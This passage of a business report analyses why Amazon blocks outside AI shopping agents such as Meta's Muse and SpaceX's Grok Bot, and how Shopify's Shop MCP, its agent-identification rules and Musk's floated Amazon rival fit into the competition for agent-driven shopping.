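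Even an ad that the agent sees may earn Amazon nothing, since Amazon says it excludes such ads before it bills advertisers. Amazon would still earn money from the sale of the filter, but it would lose that too if the agent compared shops and bought the filter elsewhere.

The $68.6 billion overstates what is at stake because it also covers ads on Prime Video and on other companies' websites. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* that Amazon doesn't publish a breakdown, but Jassy has said that sponsored products in the store are still the largest part (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). If, for illustration, they bring in $40 billion a year and outside agents take over 5% of the shopping behind them, Amazon would lose about $2 billion a year, which is a lot of money but a small part of its advertising income.

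There is no sign yet that shopping agents have reduced Amazon's advertising income. Advertising revenue grew by only 11% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 26% in the second, but Amazon blamed the slowdown mainly on the earlier date of Prime Day, its annual sale. Muse had been out for only twelve days when Amazon blocked it, so it can't have had much effect on the quarter. Amazon expects growth in the high teens in the fourth quarter. If Amazon blocked agents to protect its advertising income, it was worried about future losses.

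### What Amazon has said and what others infer

Amazon hasn't publicly given advertising as a reason for blocking any agent. Its stated reasons are security, privacy, transparency and customer experience. It came closest in the Perplexity lawsuit, where it described filtering ads as a cost of dealing with Comet but didn't mention losing ad sales.

Jassy has talked about competition more openly. According to GeekWire, he told analysts in the spring that outside agents don't have a customer's shopping history, and repeated his complaint about wrong prices. He said he expected people who want to shop at a particular retailer to start with its assistant, and that Amazon wanted to build "the best shopping assistant anywhere."

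When Amazon later blocked Muse, it objected partly because Muse could read a customer's order history. There may be good privacy reasons for the objection, but blocking Muse also preserves the advantage in shopping history that Jassy claims for Amazon's assistant.

The suggestion that advertising motivates Amazon comes from outsiders. Perplexity and Herrera had both raised it, though Perplexity had an obvious interest in doing so. EMARKETER's *Amazon’s Q3 results highlight AI’s growing influence across the organization* linked Amazon's spending on AI to its efforts against third-party agents. 字母榜 argues that Amazon wants to keep control of the place where shopping starts, and cites how Amazon has handled its own assistants. In June 2026 Amazon introduced ads in conversations with Alexa+, through which people can order a pizza or buy concert tickets. Alexa for Shopping also carries sponsored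 products.

This is good evidence that Amazon means to keep selling ads as AI takes over more of the shopping. Buy for Me supports the same conclusion. EMARKETER reported in March that Amazon took no commission for handling these purchases from other shops, and in November Amazon still listed no fee for joining. This makes more sense if Amazon wants customers to keep starting their searches on Amazon, where it can show them ads, although it might also be waiving fees for a while to attract merchants to a new service.

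None of this proves why Amazon blocked Muse or Grok Bot. An agent can be both a security risk and a threat to ad income, and either would give Amazon a reason to block it. The terms of a future deal might show which matters more. If Amazon later allows an agent that shows users sponsored products but still keeps their logins in the agent's own cloud, security was probably not the main obstacle.

### Grok models in Amazon's cloud

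Amazon objects to Grok Bot but sells access to the Grok models through its cloud business, AWS. Companies pay to use AI models from many developers through an AWS service called Bedrock. Grok 4.6 became available there on 19 August 2026, eight days after Grok Bot came out, and Musk announced it on X (24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 lands on Amazon Bedrock, putting xAI inside AWS's AI storefront* (2026)). Two weeks after users reported the block on Grok Bot, Amazon (2026) listed the newer Grok 4.7 among the models it had recently added to Bedrock.

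Jassy expects there to be six to eight leading models of similar capability within two or three years, and most companies to use several of them, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Each rival model that Bedrock offers therefore makes it more useful, and Amazon earns money when customers use one. A rival's shopping agent also brings sales to Amazon's store, but it may draw customers' attention away from Amazon's ads and its own assistant.

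Amazon has also kept its AWS business separate from its disputes with other companies over shopping agents. Its results for the quarter in which it sued Perplexity listed Perplexity among the companies with new AWS agreements. Its October results listed Meta, whose agent Amazon had blocked five weeks earlier.

Grok Bot and Amazon's shopping agents can use models from the same family. Musk said in October that SpaceX would use Claude Opus 5.5 for some of Grok Bot's work. Amazon sells access to that model through Bedrock, and it used other Claude models to build Buy for Me and, by its own account, Rufus.

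## Shops that admit agents and the talk of a rival to Amazon

Shopify launched Shop MCP on 13 October, two days before users reported the block on Grok Bot. The connection lets outside shopping agents search more than a billion products from Shopify merchants' online stores, fill a basket and pay. Developers can use it without an individual agreement with Shopify, according to Radar Digital's *Shopify launches Shop MCP for purchases with AI agents*.

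### How an agent buys through Shopify

Shop MCP lets an agent send its requests straight to Shopify's computers, without working through web pages designed for people. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools. Based on Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent*, buying the coffee filter would go like this:

1. The agent searches the catalogue. The customer doesn't have to sign in, and the developer doesn't need an API key, a code that identifies registered software.
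2. The agent fills a basket and starts a checkout. Goods from three merchants need three checkouts.
3. A customer who hasn't signed in to Shop, Shopify's service for shoppers, pays on the merchant's own page.
4. A customer who has signed in confirms the total and chooses a payment method, and the agent then places the order.

Signed-in customers can pay with Shop Pay, Shopify's digital wallet. Radar Digital reports that agents can also buy from shops that don't use Shopify. The customer approves the purchase in the Shop app, and the agent gets a single-use card number to enter at the shop's checkout. That wouldn't help on Amazon, where the block stops agents well before checkout.

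In August, Shopify also added tools to its stores' pages that let agents working inside a browser search and fill a basket without having to find the buttons on the page. Southern (2026) reported in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* that on 28 September Shopify extended the tools to the checkout, where an agent can now place the order once the buyer confirms it. The tools are in a trial and work only in Chromium-based browsers. It is unknown whether Grok Bot's browser can use them.

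### What an agent must disclose and accept

Shopify asks for more identification as an agent gets closer to paying. Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting* sets out the levels for agents that connect to stores directly and not through Shop MCP:

| How the agent identifies itself | Search and basket | Start a checkout | Place the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Yes, at the lowest request limits | No | No |
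| Cryptographic signature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Token issued by Shopify | Yes | Yes | Only with Shopify's permission |

Checkout requests must also link to a public profile of the agent, according to Shopify's *Checkout MCP*. An agent with a token has to send the customer's IP address whenever it uses a store's tools. The request fails if no customer is present, such as when the agent is running a scheduled job. An agent on this route therefore couldn't respond to a price drop at 3 a.m. by buying the filter on its own.

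Shopify is more lenient than Amazon with anonymous bots on ordinary store pages. Shopify's *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth* states that bots that don't sign their requests get the strictest limits on how many they can make. An agent like Muse, which Amazon said gave no name, would be slowed down but not necessarily blocked. Both companies want agents to identify themselves, but only Shopify gives identified agents more tools and higher limits.

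People can connect personal agents such as OpenClaw to Shop under separate conditions, described in Shopify's *Using Shop with personal AI agents*. By default, the agent only prepares the checkout, and the user pays. The user can instead set a weekly, monthly or total budget and let the agent pay without asking each time. EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* reported that shoppers must approve the amount of Shop MCP orders, but with this other connection, approving a budget is enough.

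The budget is similar to the limited pass that Amazon could offer its own customers. The agent never sees the card details, and the user can withdraw permission at any time. But the agent does get the user's address, phone number and order information, and Amazon disliked Muse's access to order histories, among other things.

In return, users are responsible for whatever the agent buys, and Shopify warns that they might lose a dispute over an unwanted purchase. Musk's promise to Grok Bot's users is more generous, if SpaceX keeps it. The agent also accepts each store's returns policy on the user's behalf, so Shopify suggests telling it not to buy from stores that refuse returns.

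Shopify bans using this connection for an automated service or background process that reads account data without the user actively directing the agent on their own device. That condition would be difficult for Grok Bot to meet because it normally runs in the cloud. Shop MCP, which is meant for companies that build agents, looks like a better fit, but no source reports that SpaceX has connected Grok Bot to it.

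### Muse and the merchants' say

Meta had a deal with Shopify before Shop MCP existed. On 22 September, two days after Amazon blocked Muse, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reported that Muse's users would be able to pay with Shop Pay in Shopify stores. *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon* (Hutchinson, 2026) covered the deal and Amazon's block together the same day.

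It isn't clear when Shop Pay payments in Muse started. According to Vaizle's *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts*, Shopify described Shop Pay in Muse as available while Meta listed it as coming soon. On 1 October, *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* (Kitson, 2026) still referred to it in the future tense.

Shopify used a default setting to share eligible stores' products with Meta on launch day, without asking each merchant first (Manic, 2026, *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel*). Merchants can turn that setting off and choose their channels one by one, but they seem to have less control over the checkout tools for browser agents. McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, found nothing in Shopify's documentation about how to switch these tools off.

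This resembles Amazon's Buy for Me, which also listed merchants first and let them opt out later. Shopify's approach is easier to defend because the merchants are its customers and manage their own product data, which makes an error like the wrongly listed stress ball less likely. But a merchant who dislikes agents may still find that Shopify has decided to admit them on its behalf, a decision Amazon insists on making for its own store.

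### Why Shopify gains where Amazon might lose

In its comparison of Shopify and Amazon, 字母榜 sees agents as a new sales channel for Shopify, because its merchants can fill an order whether the buyer began in ChatGPT, Muse or a search engine. If an agent finds a coffee filter in a Shopify merchant's store, the merchant makes a sale and Shopify has a more satisfied customer. Amazon, by contrast, also depends on people seeing the ads in its store.

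Shopify had a practical reason to bring payment into the agent as well. Previously, agents sent customers to the merchant's site to pay, and EconoTimes reports that many gave up during checkout. Shopify says that AI searches using its catalogue lead to purchases twice as often as those using data copied from web pages. Shopify is making this claim about its own product, though it makes sense that an agent with current prices would sell more than one with old prices.

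Shopify has a commercial interest in how agents shop, however. It encourages developers to use Shop MCP, which has Shopify's own wallet and shopper accounts built in, and an agent that bypasses Shop MCP needs permission to complete a purchase. Shopify also plans to pay developers through promoted placements, which would let it sell ads inside an agent and share the money with the agent's maker. That could give the maker a reason to recommend a filter that earns commission over a cheaper one that doesn't.

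Some large retailers have also moved toward admitting agents. The Paypers' *Shopify launches agentic storefronts across major AI platforms* names Walmart and Target as supporters of the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for purchases by agents that Shopify developed with Google. Supporting the standard doesn't commit a retailer to admitting every agent. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, also lists Amazon, which blocked Grok Bot, as a supporter.

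Outside retail, according to 鲍, Delta Air Lines has no arrangement that lets outside agents search for and book flights on its platform, and the review site Yelp wants AI companies to buy a licence.

### Musk's two replies

Musk first responded to the block by telling users to have the Bot shop elsewhere, where prices might be lower. This is reasonable advice for products that many shops sell, such as coffee filters, and Shopify had just made it easier to follow. It is less useful to someone who wants a product that only Amazon stocks, or who would have to pay extra for delivery elsewhere.

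Musk's second reply was "Maybe we should start a competitor to Amazon", followed by a thinking-face emoji. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk floats an Amazon rival after Grok bots get blocked* (2026) reproduces the post he was answering, in which the user with the returns Bot suggested an "X Shop". Musk didn't adopt the name or announce a company, product or launch date. 财联社 said he might only have been mocking Amazon.

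The same user later proposed calling the shop "Grokazon" and asked for X membership to include fast delivery. On 21 November, more than five weeks after Musk's post, 鲍 reported that there was still no concrete plan, and no later announcement has surfaced.

Duprey (2026), in *Is Elon Musk About to Create the Next Amazon?*, makes a case for taking the remark seriously. Musk has started companies before to get around a problem, and SpaceX has $100 billion in cash. SpaceX could therefore afford to start a shop, but the cash doesn't show that it intends to. It has said that it plans to invest in its Starship rocket, its Starlink satellites and AI. In the second quarter of 2026, its capital spending was already $18.4 billion, more than twice its revenue, and it made a net loss of $541 million.

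A Musk shop wouldn't necessarily need warehouses. Mullick suggests it could be a marketplace on X, a service that connects shoppers with independent retailers, or an interface for agents to buy through. SpaceX could probably build a modest version of the last two on Shopify's catalogue and earn commission on sales. It would compete with Amazon's product search, but merchants would still have to deliver the orders.

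### Paul Graham's argument

Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, had already argued that Amazon was giving rivals an opening. webindia123's *Paul Graham says Amazons AI agent restrictions could open door* (2026) reported this on 8 October, a week before the complaints about Grok Bot. According to 财联社, he reasoned that people want agents to buy things for them, that this is one of the main uses of agents, and that they don't want to use Amazon's agent for it. He therefore thought the ban gave a competitor a chance to grow quickly, one he had not seen before.

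A new shop normally has to persuade people to break a habit, which is slow and expensive. But an agent that can't enter Amazon has to go somewhere else, and its user may not care which shop the product comes from, so a new shop could win an order from a customer who has never heard of it. Payment is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. Shop Pay reaches more than 250 million shoppers, and Shopify now offers it to brands on any platform, according to The Paypers' *Shopify opens Shop Pay to all brands on any platform*.

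Graham's weakest premise is that people don't want Amazon's agent. Duprey quotes Jassy as saying that over 350 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in twelve months, and that American users spend over 40% more per order than customers who don't use it. Neither figure is conclusive, because the assistant also answers ordinary searches, and someone buying an expensive camera is more likely to ask for advice than someone buying batteries. Still, it is hard to argue that customers have rejected the assistant.

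Amazon's wide selection protects it less than it once did, because agents can now search more than a billion products on Shopify. For common goods there will usually be an alternative, though the number of listings doesn't show whether they include the specific product a customer wants.

Delivery is a bigger obstacle for a rival. Suppose a Shopify merchant sells the filter for $15 plus $5 postage, and Amazon sells it for $18. A member of Prime, Amazon's paid programme, has already paid for delivery and would save $2 by ordering from Amazon by hand. The gap grows with a larger order, because a customer who buys a filter, a descaler and two mugs from three merchants may pay postage three times and face three returns policies. The user who came up with Grokazon seems to have understood this, since the idea included fast delivery for members, which is roughly what Prime offers.

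Shopping by outside agents also still looks small next to Amazon's business. Going by Zuckerberg's October figures, about 2.5 million people had shopped with Muse, spending an average of about $200 per purchase. If each made one purchase, the total would be around $500 million. Amazon's revenue outside its cloud business was about $158 billion in the second quarter alone, so even if every Muse purchase had been taken from Amazon, it would have lost roughly 0.3% of one quarter's revenue. People may have bought more than once, and the number of Muse users was growing fast. Digital Applied cites a Shopify figure of 15-fold growth in orders from AI, but orders can grow rapidly from a very low base and still be few.

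Graham could be right about where this is heading even if the current numbers are small. Timing is a bigger difficulty for a new rival, which would need years to build anything like Amazon's delivery network, while Amazon could let agents in as soon as it thought it was losing too many orders. Jassy has said that he expects to work with agents eventually. In the meantime, shops that already have goods, customers and delivery, such as Walmart and Shopify's merchants, are best placed to profit.
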